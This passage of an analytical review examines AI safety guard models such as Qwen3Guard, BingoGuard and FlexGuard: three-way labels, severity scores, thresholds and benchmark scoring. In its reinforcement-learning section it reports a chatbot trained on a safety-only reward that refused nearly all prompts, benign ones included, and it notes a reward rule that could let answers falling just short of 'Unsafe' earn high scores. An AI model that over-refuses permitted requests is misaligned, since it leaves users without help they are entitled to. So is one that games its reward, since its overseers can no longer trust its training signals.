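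2. They trained two models on A with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, so that a strict model leaned towards "unsafe" and a loose model leaned towards "safe".
3. Both models labelled B. If they agreed, the example got that label, and if they conflicted, it became "Controversial".
4. The researchers then swapped the halves, training on B and labelling A.

The split keeps a model from labelling examples that it has already seen and may have memorised.

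Zhao and colleagues contradict themselves about the second step. They write that the strict model got extra safe examples and the loose model got extra unsafe ones, but their early experiments showed that extra safe examples make a model more permissive. They probably swapped the two descriptions, because a classifier that sees more safe examples normally predicts "safe" more often. The current online version still contains the contradiction, so anyone repeating the method should check which model flags more content.

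A simplified calculation shows which examples the method picks out. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier learns from k times as many safe examples as a balanced dataset contains. Its odds of "unsafe" are then

new odds = balanced odds / k

If the training data has k safe examples for every unsafe one, the classifier will call an example unsafe only if a balanced model would give it a probability above k / (1 + k). This cut-off is 67% with twice as many safe examples and 33% with twice as many unsafe ones. A strict and a loose model trained with these ratios would disagree about exactly the examples between 33% and 67%. Zhao and colleagues don't give their final ratios, and real models follow the formula only approximately. Still, "Controversial" seems to cover roughly the examples to which a balanced model would give a middling probability.

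For instance, a balanced model might give the comment "People like you shouldn't be allowed to have kids" a 55% chance of being unsafe. The strict model would flag it and the loose model would pass it, so its label would be "Controversial". If the balanced model gave it a 90% chance, the strict and loose models would both flag it, even if a third of annotators would consider it only rude.

The label measures how easily a different training mix would change the verdict, not how many people disagree about it. A text may be near the boundary because the source datasets follow different policies, which is the case Zhao and colleagues want to capture. It may also be there because annotators mislabelled similar texts, or because it resembles nothing in the training data. Two separately trained models will also disagree on some examples by chance. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many examples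 received the controversial label or compare the label with the votes of a human panel.

### Label distillation

The researchers then tried to remove labelling errors with a step they call label distillation. They split the data in half again, trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on one half and used it to correct the labels of the other. They trained the final guard models on the corrected labels.

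This raised the 4B model's average F1 slightly. On a scale from 0 to 100, F1 rose by 0.5 points in strict mode and 1.1 in loose mode for prompts, and by 0.5 and 0.8 for responses. Zhao and colleagues conclude that distillation filtered out noisy labels and made the boundaries between the categories clearer. But clearer boundaries don't necessarily mean that the labels are closer to human opinion. If the larger model confidently assigns a disputed text to one side, the correction could remove a "Controversial" label that the text deserved.

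### Does the third label raise F1?

Zhao and colleagues also trained a 4B model without the "Controversial" label and compared it with the three-label model before distillation. They used seven prompt benchmarks and seven response benchmarks, all with binary labels, so they had to collapse the three-label model's verdicts into two labels for scoring. The following table averages their per-benchmark scores.

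| 4B model | Average F1, prompts | Average F1, responses |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 85.8 | 82.2 |
| Three labels, strict mode | 85.6 | 83.1 |
| Three labels, loose mode | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Three labels, better mode for each benchmark | 89.4 | 83.4 |

On prompts, the third label didn't help a user who keeps to one mode, because both modes scored slightly below the two-label model. The 3.6-point gain appears only if the user picks the better mode for each benchmark, and knowing which is better requires the benchmark's answers.

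On responses, the three-label model in strict mode beat the two-label model by one point. Most of this gain came from a single benchmark, which Zhao and colleagues built from the reasoning and answers of chatbots that "think" before they reply. The three-label model scored 82.5 on it in strict mode, and the two-label model scored 77.1. Without that benchmark, strict mode's advantage shrinks to 0.2 points. One benchmark and one training run per model are too little evidence to conclude that the third label improves detection of harmful reasoning.

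Zhao and colleagues say that the better of the two modes beats the two-label model on most datasets. It wins on nine of the 14, ties on two and loses on three. That is a fair description of a model that can switch between modes, but it doesn't show that either mode is more accurate in general.

### The headline score uses both modes

Qwen3Guard's published averages depend on the same choice. The 8B model averages an F1 of 90.0 on English prompts, ahead of 87.0 for PolyGuard, the best competing guard model in the comparison. Zhao and colleagues state under the table that they used Qwen3Guard's better mode for each benchmark. The competing models had only one setting each. When the same mode is used throughout, the 8B model averages 86.2 in strict and 86.3 in loose, both slightly below PolyGuard.

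On English responses, Qwen3Guard leads in either mode. The 8B model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard, the next best. Qwen3Guard is therefore a strong classifier, but its lead on English prompts depends on switching between the two modes.

Other developers have adopted this way of scoring. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) present guard models for a chip that their company, Exstill, is designing. The models use Qwen3Guard's three labels, and the paper also reports the better mode for each benchmark. Meta's Llama Guard 4, which is included in the comparison, has only one mode to report because it can only label content safe or unsafe.

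A later measurement of Qwen3Guard's 4B model gave an average of 89.9 on English prompts, close to the 89.3 that Zhao and colleagues report. Most of the difference comes from WildGuard's test set, where the new score is 89.2. Zhao and colleagues report a strict-mode score of 85.6 in their main results but 88.4 in their distillation results, so the 85.6 may be a typo.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa also tested the models on harmless prompts that sound harmful. The 4B Qwen3Guard model flagged 23.8% of those in the PHTest benchmark and 82.2% of a thousand especially difficult ones from OR-Bench. Exstill's 4B model, which has the same three labels, flagged 9.8% and 7.2%. A middle label evidently doesn't prevent false alarms by itself. The researchers don't say whether a "Controversial" verdict counted as a flag, so it is unclear how much loose mode would reduce Qwen3Guard's figures.

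### Different policies or different mixtures?

The large gains from switching modes come from a few benchmarks. For each benchmark, the table lists the 4B model's pre-distillation F1 on prompts and the share of prompts that are unsafe.

| Benchmark | Unsafe prompts | Two labels | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 13% | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI moderation | 31% | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
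| WildGuard | 44% | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 54% | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 65% | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |

Almost all of the improvement over two labels comes from ToxicChat, OpenAI's set and the first Aegis set. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in policy. They consider Aegis strict and the other two more permissive, so counting controversial prompts as unsafe matches Aegis's labels better. They point out a similar problem with WildGuard's model, which fits Aegis well but flags too much on OpenAI's set.

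The Qwen3Guard Technical Report also finds that benchmarks disagree more about prompts than about responses. It suggests this is because some dataset makers allow borderline prompts, trusting the chatbot to answer them safely, while others want to stop risky prompts before the chatbot sees them. If someone asks how burglars choose a house, for example, one platform might let the chatbot explain how to protect a home, while another blocks the question. Once there is an answer to judge, both platforms may agree that it is harmless.

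Policy can have a large effect on scores, as Qwen's in-house Chinese benchmark on political topics shows. On its prompts, the 8B model had an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode and 72.3 in loose mode, while the competing models scored between 6 and 48. Political sensitivity is one of Qwen3Guard's categories, but the other models may have followed a different policy, so their low scores don't show that they misunderstood the prompts.

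However, the mix of safe and unsafe prompts in each benchmark could also explain the table. Loose mode scores higher on the two benchmarks with the fewest unsafe prompts, and strict mode scores higher on all the others. As with the two Aegis models, a guard that flags more tends to have a higher F1 when most items are unsafe, even if every benchmark follows the same policy.

Error rates from another test show how large this effect could be. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) ran the 8B Qwen3Guard model on 1,479 harmful and 1,716 safe requests. The model flagged 29.3% of the safe requests in strict mode and 5.9% in loose mode. The reported F1 scores imply that it caught about 86% of the harmful requests in strict mode and 50% in loose mode. If these rates stayed fixed, F1 would vary with the share of harmful requests as follows:

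| Share of unsafe requests | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| 13%, as in ToxicChat | 45 | 53 |
| 31%, as in OpenAI's set | 69 | 62 |
| 65%, as in Aegis | 85 | 66 |

The mixture alone could therefore make loose mode better on ToxicChat and strict mode better on Aegis. It wouldn't explain the result on OpenAI's set, where this calculation favours strict mode but loose mode scored 12 points higher. A more permissive policy is a plausible explanation for that result. Both causes probably contribute, and F1 can't separate them.

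The results on Aegis 2.0 are also hard to explain by policy alone. NVIDIA apparently counts "Needs Caution" as safe in that version, so the labels should suit loose mode, but strict mode scored almost five points higher. Perhaps Qwen's "Controversial" and NVIDIA's "Needs Caution" cover rather different texts, even though both are meant to mark ambiguous content.

The switch is useful to a platform regardless of the explanation. Its staff can choose the better mode if they know they want a strict policy, or if they can test both modes on a sample of their own messages. The ablation supports that use, but not the idea that a third label makes verdicts more accurate when nobody knows which mode to choose.

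### The missing threshold test

Users can also make a two-label model stricter or looser by moving its threshold. Zhao and colleagues gave the three-label model two settings but scored the two-label model only on its default verdict. A fair test would try several thresholds for the two-label model and choose the best one for each benchmark. Zhao and colleagues knew of this approach, since they mention that the developers of Google's ShieldGemma adjust thresholds for different policies.

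The published scores suggest that such a test could change the result. On five of the seven prompt benchmarks, the two-label model's F1 lies between those of strict and loose mode, usually closer to strict. This would fit if strict mode, loose mode and the two-label model's default were points on roughly the same scale. NVIDIA's strict and loose models also ranked texts almost equally well despite their different F1 scores. Neither fact proves that a tuned threshold would match switching between strict and loose mode.

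Ovalle and colleagues come closest to the missing test, although they had no two-label version of Qwen3Guard. They calculated two scores from the 8B model's probabilities for its three labels:

strict score = p(Controversial) + p(Unsafe)

loose score = p(Unsafe)

They then set a threshold on each score so that the model flagged no more than 5% or 10% of safe items.

| Score and limit on false alarms | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught |
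|---|---|---|
| Strict score, 5% | 43.2% | 66.3% |
| Loose score, 5% | 47.1% | 64.9% |
| Strict score, 10% | 57.9% | 78.1% |
| Loose score, 10% | 61.9% | 77.0% |

At the same rate of false alarms, the two scores perform similarly. The loose score is somewhat better on requests, and the strict score is slightly better on responses. Most of the large difference between the default modes therefore comes from where they set the cutoff between harmful and safe content, not from how well they separate the two.

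Setting a threshold on the probabilities also gives a team more options than strict and loose mode. A team that can tolerate false alarms on 10% of safe requests couldn't use strict mode, which flags 29.3% of them. Loose mode would stay within the limit but catch only about half of the harmful requests. A threshold on the loose score would catch 61.9% within the same limit. Choosing the threshold requires labelled examples from the team's own traffic, but so does making an informed choice between strict and loose mode.

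Ovalle and colleagues designed their own guard model, Iris Content Guard, to give continuous scores for 14 categories of harm. With a 5% limit, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, far more than Qwen3Guard. But they built the benchmark and trained their model on its policy, while Qwen3Guard followed its own policy. The models also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that continuous scores are better than three labels.

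Their test also includes many deliberately ambiguous requests, both harmful and harmless, so false alarms are more likely than in ordinary use. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports much lower false-positive rates on benign data. The 4B and 8B models that write verdicts stayed below 0.8% in both modes, though strict mode's rate was often several times the other's. How many false alarms strict mode adds therefore depends heavily on how often users write something borderline.

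### The same mode in different languages

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but a given mode doesn't apply the same standard in all of them. Zhao and colleagues tested it on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that native speakers translated and adapted into many languages. The table gives the 8B model's F1 for a few of these languages.

| Language | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
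| English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| Russian | 91.9 | 68.0 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 |

The scores are within four points of each other in strict mode but range from 43.5 to 77.4 in loose mode. If nearly everything the model flagged was toxic, loose mode caught about 63% of the toxic prompts in Spanish and 28% in Arabic. The model seems to label many prompts "Controversial" in Arabic that it would label "Unsafe" in Spanish.

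A platform that picks loose mode to allow some rude language could therefore end up with much weaker moderation for its Arabic-speaking users. Local norms might justify some of the difference, and the prompts vary across languages because translators adapted them. But Zhao and colleagues warn that the model may be insensitive to regional norms, and most of its multilingual training data came from machine translation, so it seems more likely that the boundary between the two labels shifted by accident. Separate thresholds for each language could correct this, which a single switch for all languages can't do.

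### How the label counts in further training

Qwen's researchers also use Qwen3Guard to train other models, which means deciding how to count a "Controversial" verdict. To train the version that checks responses token by token, they needed to find the token at which each harmful response first becomes unsafe. They cut a response off after a given token and had several language models continue it. The token became a candidate for that point if Qwen3Guard called at least 85% of the completed responses unsafe or controversial, so the middle label counted as unsafe.

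A larger Qwen model then classified the text up to that token, without predicting how it might continue. If it also classified the text as unsafe, the token marked the start of the harm, and that token and all later ones received the whole response's original label, which could be "Controversial". But the larger model could only label text safe or unsafe, so a response that is controversial throughout but never plainly unsafe may have had no clear starting point. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they handled such cases.

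Qwen3Guard's verdicts also served as rewards for training a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes several answers and learns to produce more of those that earn a high reward. The first reward depended only on safety. An answer scored 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the answer and the reasoning before it "Safe", and 0 otherwise. This is strict mode, which counts "Controversial" as "Unsafe".

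The second reward, which they call hybrid, also used another model's rating of how helpful the answer was:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning or answer | Helpfulness rating, but at most −10 |
| Refusal | Helpfulness rating, but at most −5 |
| Anything else | Helpfulness rating |

Here Zhao and colleagues don't say how they treat "Controversial". If "unsafe" means only the label "Unsafe", a controversial answer can earn its full helpfulness rating, as in loose mode. If it means anything not labelled "Safe", a controversial answer receives the penalty of at least −10. Under the first rule, a chatbot could learn to earn high rewards with answers that fall just short of "Unsafe".

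The chatbot responded to 2,000 harmful and 210 benign test prompts. WildGuard and a large Qwen model judged whether its responses were safe, so the same guard was not used for both training and testing. The results below are for responses without visible reasoning.

| Training | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
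| Safety reward only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

With the safety reward alone, the chatbot learned to refuse almost everything. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the chatbot must have refused at least 64% of the benign ones, even if it refused every harmful one. Counting "Controversial" as unsafe may have contributed, because it made refusal the surest way to earn a reward on sensitive topics. But the safety reward didn't penalise refusals, so the chatbot might have learned to do the same under loose mode.

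The hybrid reward reduced refusals to 5.3%. In one example, a user asks how to make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look like an accident, supposedly for a thriller. The original chatbot describes a hidden mechanism in the staircase, while the retrained one gives advice on motives, red herrings and consequences. The Qwen judge still labeled 13.5% of the retrained chatbot's answers unsafe. Some of them may be controversial answers that the reward let through, but the judge was also stricter than WildGuard before the training. An experiment that changed only the treatment of "Controversial" would show how much that treatment matters.

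### A successor without the middle label

A few months later, another team at Alibaba described *YuFeng-XGuard* (Alibaba-AAIG, 2026), a guard model that gives a risk category and a confidence score instead of a third label. The first token it outputs names the category, and the probability of that token is the score. The model can then write an explanation if a moderator needs one.

Users can set a threshold on the score, as with a two-label guard. They can also change the policy of the larger, 8B model by adding instructions, for example to introduce a new category or widen an existing one. Adding instructions gives more precise control than switching between strict and loose mode. A platform for crime writers could allow fictional violence and still block detailed advice on fraud, whereas loose mode would let through all controversial content.

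The team also treated conflicting labels differently. When they relabelled data from many sources under one policy, some examples changed from safe to unsafe or the other way round. They removed some of these examples, about 10% of the data, to make the standard more consistent for the model. Zhao and colleagues would want to label examples "Controversial" when policies really differ on them. Alibaba-AAIG instead leave the user to describe the desired policy, which works only if the user can anticipate the difficult cases and the model follows the instructions.

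## Severity levels and continuous scores: BingoGuard and FlexGuard

Three labels give a platform two possible cut-offs between what it allows and what it blocks. A company that runs a children's app, a general chatbot and a tool for novelists may want a different cut-off for each, so it would need at least three. A threshold on a guard model's probability can be set anywhere, but that probability doesn't measure severity. Two research groups have therefore trained guard models to grade severity. BingoGuard sorts chatbot responses into five levels, and FlexGuard gives each text a score from 0 to 100.

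### Severity and probability in commercial filters

Companies that sell content filters don't all use the same measure. According to Google's *Safety settings* page, the filter for its Gemini models blocks content by the probability that it is unsafe, not by how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. The filters for Google's cloud customers, described in *Safety and content filters*, give each category of harm separate scores for probability and severity.

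According to Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*, text gets a severity level from 0 to 7 that reflects the consequences of showing it. Customers can merge neighbouring levels into a four-level scale.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers combined severity and likelihood in a four-level scale of how harmful a chatbot's failures were. An answer reaches the highest level if it could cause severe harm or is very likely to cause moderate harm. This likelihood is about what might happen after someone reads the answer, whereas a guard model's probability is only about whether an annotator would label the answer unsafe.

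### BingoGuard's rubrics

Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *BingoGuard*, wrote a severity rubric for each of 11 topics: violent crime, sex-related crime, sexual content, hate and discrimination, non-violent illegal activity, profanity, privacy invasion, intellectual property, self-harm, misinformation and weapons. Level 0 is safe, and levels 1 to 4 run from low to extreme risk. Seven dimensions guide the levels:

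- Intention: does the response educate or mean to cause harm?
- Content: does it discuss harmful behaviour, give instructions or encourage it?
- Impact: does it affect one person or a whole group?
- Context: is it harmful in every context or only in some?
- Subjectivity: does it report facts or give opinions?
- Attitude: does it warn against the harm, stay neutral or approve?
- Graphic detail: does it describe the harm vividly?

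For privacy invasion, the rubric works out as follows.

| Level | What the response contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | An educational explanation of privacy threats, or news about past data breaches |
| 2 | General or fictional information about hacking, such as the plot of a film |
| 3 | Detailed instructions for spying on someone, or a real person's identity number |
| 4 | Real political or commercial secrets, or a detailed plan for breaking into a government computer |

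If a response has several possible meanings, the rules require annotators to choose the lowest severity level that fits any of them. Yin and colleagues give the example of a response about consuming "coke", which could mean cocaine or Coca-Cola. A low level can therefore mean either that the harm is small or that context is missing. NVIDIA's "Needs Caution" label combined the same two cases.

The levels also aren't comparable between topics. For violent crime, level 3 includes detailed instructions for hurting someone. For profanity it includes personal insults, and for sexual content it includes condom advertisements. Blocking everything from level 3 up would remove all three, so a platform would probably want a separate cut-off for each topic.

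To check the rubrics, at least three annotators graded each of 200 responses. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.67, and Fleiss' kappa, which gives none, was 0.53. Annotators agreed less when they graded the severity of cyberbullying. But five of the annotators were co-authors of the paper, according to its appendix, and presumably knew the rubrics well. Yin and colleagues also designed the test responses to represent particular levels, so real chatbot output may be harder to grade.

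### Does the probability of "unsafe" track severity?

The test set has 988 harmful responses, from level 1 to level 4. The table shows the share of responses at each level that each of five models flagged as unsafe.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 10% | 46% | 77% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 7% | 50% | 86% | 83% |
| MD-Judge | 17% | 62% | 90% | 90% |
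| GPT-4o | 21% | 69% | 93% | 93% |
| BingoGuard | 19% | 75% | 95% | 97% |

All five flagged far more responses at level 3 than at level 1, but they hardly distinguished level 3 from level 4. The low figures for level 1 are mostly due to a difference in policy, since many other policies allow news reports and educational material. Yin and colleagues found that training BingoGuard to flag level 1 responses made it worse on other benchmarks, so they left those responses out of its safe/unsafe training.

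The BingoGuard paper concludes that a guard model's probability of "unsafe" is only weakly correlated with severity, though it doesn't calculate a correlation coefficient. One piece of evidence is the average probability at each severity level, which didn't rise steadily with severity for Llama Guard 3 or MD-Judge. For Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard, the average was above 90% at every level.

Those averages probably cover only the responses that a model had already flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 10% of the level 1 responses and must have given the rest at most a 50% chance of being unsafe, so its average over all level 1 responses can't exceed about 55%. The same reasoning gives an average of at least 70% at level 3. So over all responses, the predicted probability of being unsafe does rise between mild and serious harm.

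The other evidence comes from 279 questions that have several responses each in the test set. Yin and colleagues ranked the responses to each question by probability and by severity. The two rankings differed for 56 questions with Llama Guard 3 (20%), 70 with MD-Judge (25%) and 80 with BingoGuard (29%). With two responses per question, random rankings would differ half the time, so the probabilities contain some information about severity. BingoGuard did worst, although it was the only one of the three trained on severity levels.

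Individual errors can still be large. MD-Judge assigned only a 26% probability of being unsafe to a level 4 answer that cheerfully recited a white supremacist slogan, but 65% to a level 1 answer that explained why chemical attacks are illegal and where to get medical help. A platform that wants moderators to see the worst material first couldn't rely on these probabilities.

BingoGuard can also grade severity directly if given the rubric for the topic. Its F1, averaged over the severity levels, was 78.4, compared with 54.3 for GPT-4o given five examples.

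### Does severity training improve detection?

Adding severity levels to BingoGuard's training had little effect on detection in the paper's own experiment, although the abstract states that it significantly improves detection. When Yin and colleagues left out the severity task, the model's average F1 on three public response benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 84.5, and the share of harmful responses it detected on their own test set fell from 79.2% to 78.9%. They write in the results that the task had "little to no influence". Replacing easy training examples with harder ones helped more, adding two to three points.

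Learning to separate safe from unsafe content did help the model grade severity. A model trained only to grade severity had an average F1 of 69.3, nine points below the full BingoGuard, which was trained on both tasks. The severity task had only 2,600 training examples, so the full model probably learned a good deal about harmful content in general from the much larger set of binary labels.

### Three rules from five tiers

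Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *FlexGuard* that platforms apply different rules to the same material. X, for example, allows consensual adult content if users label it properly, while some Reddit communities ban it. To test whether guard models can adapt, they built FlexBench, a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses in five tiers of severity, with three cutoffs between tiers.

| Rule | Allowed | Blocked | Share blocked |
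|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Benign | Low, moderate, high, extreme | 50% |
| Moderate | Benign, low | Moderate, high, extreme | 37.5% |
| Loose | Benign, low, moderate | High, extreme | 25% |

A language model proposed the tier for each item, and human annotators checked and corrected it in two rounds. The proposals raised the annotators' speed from about 25 items an hour to 90. The model and the humans agreed on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses, so the annotators changed many of its labels. Agreement might have been lower if they hadn't seen the model's answer first.

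Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. It writes a short analysis of a text, then gives a harm category and a score from 0 to 100. Each tier covers 20 points. In one example, a response describes several methods of torture. FlexGuard starts from 80 for detailed violence and adds 14 points for factors such as the number of methods, for a score of 94.

The rubric for prompts, like BingoGuard's, mixes severity with uncertainty. It subtracts points for vague wording and describes the middle tier partly as a "probing inquiry" with unclear intent. A score of 50 might therefore mean either a moderately harmful request or one whose purpose is unclear.

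### Squeezing scores to fit binary labels

FlexGuard's training data came from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard, which had no severity scores. Ding and colleagues had another language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score each item from 0 to 100 under the rubric. These scores sometimes conflicted with the original labels, so the researchers squeezed them into one range for safe items and another for unsafe ones:

new score = a + (old score / 100) × (b − a)

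For items labelled safe, a is 0 and b is 40. For items labelled unsafe, a is 40 and b is 100. A judge's score of 70 therefore becomes 28 for an item labelled safe, and a score of 30 becomes 58 for an item labelled unsafe.

This keeps the order of items within each label, but it also changes scores that didn't conflict with their labels. For example, an unsafe item with a score of 50 moves to 70, which takes it from the moderate tier to the high tier. Every unsafe item that the judge scored above 33 ends up above 60, where the loose rule starts to block. The rescaling still raised the judge's agreement with human annotators in a sample of 1,000 training items, from 69.9% to 72.1% on prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% on responses.

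The binary labels thus determine which content scores above 40, and they reflect the policies used to assign them. NVIDIA counted "Needs Caution" as safe in its Aegis 2.0 experiments. If Ding and colleagues did the same, all of that ambiguous content scores at most 40.

The two agreement figures before the squeeze are identical to those for the FlexBench annotations, which came from a different sample, so one pair may be a copying error. Doubao-1.6-Pro may also have proposed the FlexBench labels. Even if it didn't, the training and benchmark labels used the same rubric, so FlexGuard was trained on the benchmark's own standard. The older guard models in the comparison were trained on other policies, while general language models such as GPT-5 were given the rubric for each rule in their prompts.

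### Choosing the thresholds

A platform can take FlexGuard's threshold from the rubric, which sets it at 20 for the strict rule, 40 for the moderate rule and 60 for the loose rule. Alternatively, it can label a small sample under its own policy, try every threshold and keep the one with the best F1.

For each rule, Ding and colleagues also tuned a threshold on the probabilities of older guard models. Both they and Ovalle and colleagues applied a threshold to Qwen3Guard's probabilities too, although Ding and colleagues' formula apparently ignores the probability of "Controversial". *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a platform that uses such a threshold as its strictness setting, says however that this is impossible with Qwen3Guard because the model outputs text labels. The table gives F1 on prompts.

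| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| FlexGuard, rubric thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 80.3 | 76.6 |
| Doubao-1.8, told each rule | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, tuned thresholds | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 75.1 | 67.1 |
| BingoGuard, tuned level | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.2 | 68.3 |
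| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 53.7 | 40.0 |

Qwen3Guard scores 16 points lower under its worst rule than under its best, while FlexGuard scores 5.7 points lower. On responses, the gaps are 12 and 6.9 points. Ding and colleagues take Qwen3Guard's gaps as evidence that adjusting a binary model's threshold doesn't make it reliable under different rules.

Part of each loss comes from the benchmark, because fewer items are unsafe under the loose rule and that alone lowers F1, as with Qwen3Guard's benchmarks. A model that catches 80% of unsafe items and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would have an F1 of 84 under the strict rule and 76 under the loose one. Comparing models under the same rule avoids this problem. FlexGuard is only one point ahead of Qwen3Guard under the strict rule but 11 ahead under the loose one.

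The tuning of the older models also seems to have gone wrong in places. On responses under the moderate rule, WildGuard scored 77.5 with its default verdicts and 54.5 with a "tuned" threshold, which is exactly the score for flagging everything. Qwen3Guard's default loose mode averaged 77.8 on responses, better than the 76.6 it got with tuned thresholds. FlexGuard's average was 80.3, so its lead over the best competing result on responses is about 2.5 points. (The paper puts its lead over GPT-5 at 9.64%, but the published scores give 2.9 points, or 3.7%.)

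On public benchmarks with binary labels, FlexGuard has no clear advantage. Its average on prompts is about 84, the same as Qwen3Guard's loose mode and BingoGuard. On responses, Ding and colleagues report an average of 88.3, but the six underlying scores average 87.6, the same as Qwen3Guard's loose mode. As in the BingoGuard experiment, grading severity seems to do little to help a model tell safe content from unsafe.

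### What the rubric scores add

Ding and colleagues trained simpler versions of FlexGuard to find out which parts mattered. They trained one only on binary labels and another on softened binary labels, which were random numbers centred on 20 for safe items and 80 for unsafe ones. The table shows F1 on FlexBench.

| Training | Prompts: average | Prompts: worst | Responses: average | Responses: worst |
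|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary labels | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.6 | 56.2 |
| Softened binary labels | 64.6 | 51.9 | 58.5 | 46.7 |
| Rubric scores, squeezed | 77.9 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| Full FlexGuard | 81.8 | 78.3 | 80.3 | 75.8 |

Softening the labels did not help, which makes sense because a random number around 80 contains no information about which unsafe items are worse. The rubric scores do contain that information, and they raised the average by 13 to 14 points over binary labels. The full version adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a score close to the target and for the right category. When the researchers rewarded only the category, the average fell to 69.7 on prompts and 65.8 on responses, so rewarding close scores evidently helps.

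The size of the gain is less certain. The binary version scored 64.3 on prompts. WildGuard, another binary model whose training data overlaps with FlexGuard's, scored 71.3 with its default verdicts, so a better-trained binary version would have narrowed the gap. The rubric versions also learned to write out their reasoning, which may have helped regardless of the scores.

### What "calibrated" means here

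Ding and colleagues call FlexGuard's output a "calibrated continuous risk score". They use "calibrated" both for compressing the judge's scores to fit the binary labels and for tuning a threshold on labelled examples. Neither is calibration in the statistical sense, where a model's predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A severity score of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of such texts are unsafe, so there is no obvious frequency to compare it with.

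The evidence that the scores follow severity is a Spearman rank correlation between human tiers and the scores from the judge, Doubao-1.6-Pro. The correlation was 0.83 on prompts and 0.81 on responses, where 1 means exactly the same order. This is strong evidence about the judge, but it doesn't measure FlexGuard's own scores. A rank correlation also can't detect a scale that is too high or too low throughout. Adding ten points to every score would leave the correlation unchanged but make the rubric's thresholds wrong.

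The results with rubric thresholds are a better test of the scale. If FlexGuard's scores lined up with the human tiers, the rubric thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 should work about as well as tuned ones. They nearly do on prompts, but for responses under the loose rule, the rubric threshold scores 77.0 and the tuned one 82.4. The squeeze may be partly responsible, since it pushes moderately harmful items above 60.

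A statistical test would look more like the one in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models acting as moderators. It measures expected calibration error (ECE), which ranged from 0.13 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama flagged too much, so its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones. Of the ranked models, OLMo had the lowest ECE but missed more harmful content than any other, so a low ECE alone doesn't show that a model moderates well.

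If FlexGuard gave a probability for each tier, Ding and colleagues could run a similar test. They could take the items it gave a 30% chance of being "high" or worse and check whether human annotators rated 30% of them that way. They report neither an ECE nor a Brier score.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) presents a guard that grades the actions of AI agents from 0 to 4. The paper states that the intermediate levels are not calibrated probabilities. The guard's training examples used only levels 0 and 4, and levels 1 and 3 never appeared in its reported predictions. The researchers didn't test whether five levels work better than two.

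More explicit criteria can make levels easier to reproduce. *SciHazard* (2026) grades scientific questions from 1 to 5 by rating them on two axes and looking up the result in a fixed table. One axis runs from defensive work to explicit weaponization. A committee of three language models gave the same level as human experts on 91.4% of 360 questions and was never more than one level off. These questions cover a much narrower field than FlexBench, so the higher agreement may not be due to the rubric alone.

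### Five levels made from disagreement

The largest of these datasets, *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026), labels 1.5 million images, requests about images and chatbot responses. For requests and responses, its five levels reflect the combined verdicts of three guard models rather than severity. One of the three is Qwen3Guard, whose "Controversial" label itself comes mostly from conflicts between models. If all three agreed, the item went into "safe core" or "unsafe core". Other combinations of verdicts went into "safe leaning disputed", "boundary uncertain" or "unsafe leaning disputed".

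Wang and colleagues describe the resulting score as a measure of risk severity, but these levels record how far the guard models agreed. A mild insult that all three flag would go in the top level, and a request for dangerous instructions that divides them would go in the middle. (For images, two language models assigned a level directly, so the same scale has two meanings.)

To order the combinations, the researchers checked how often each was unsafe according to two existing datasets. For requests, the rates were 3%, 21%, 56%, 85% and 97%, from the lowest level to the highest. Tying the levels to observed frequencies is closer to statistical calibration than anything in the FlexGuard paper. But the researchers used the same data to build the levels, so the rates don't show how well they would hold on other data.

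The order partly matches human judgments of risk. Annotators judged the item with the higher level riskier 80% of the time when two items were at least two levels apart, and 62% of the time when the levels were adjacent. One likely reason for the match is that guard models recognise serious harm more easily, as they did on BingoGuard's test set.

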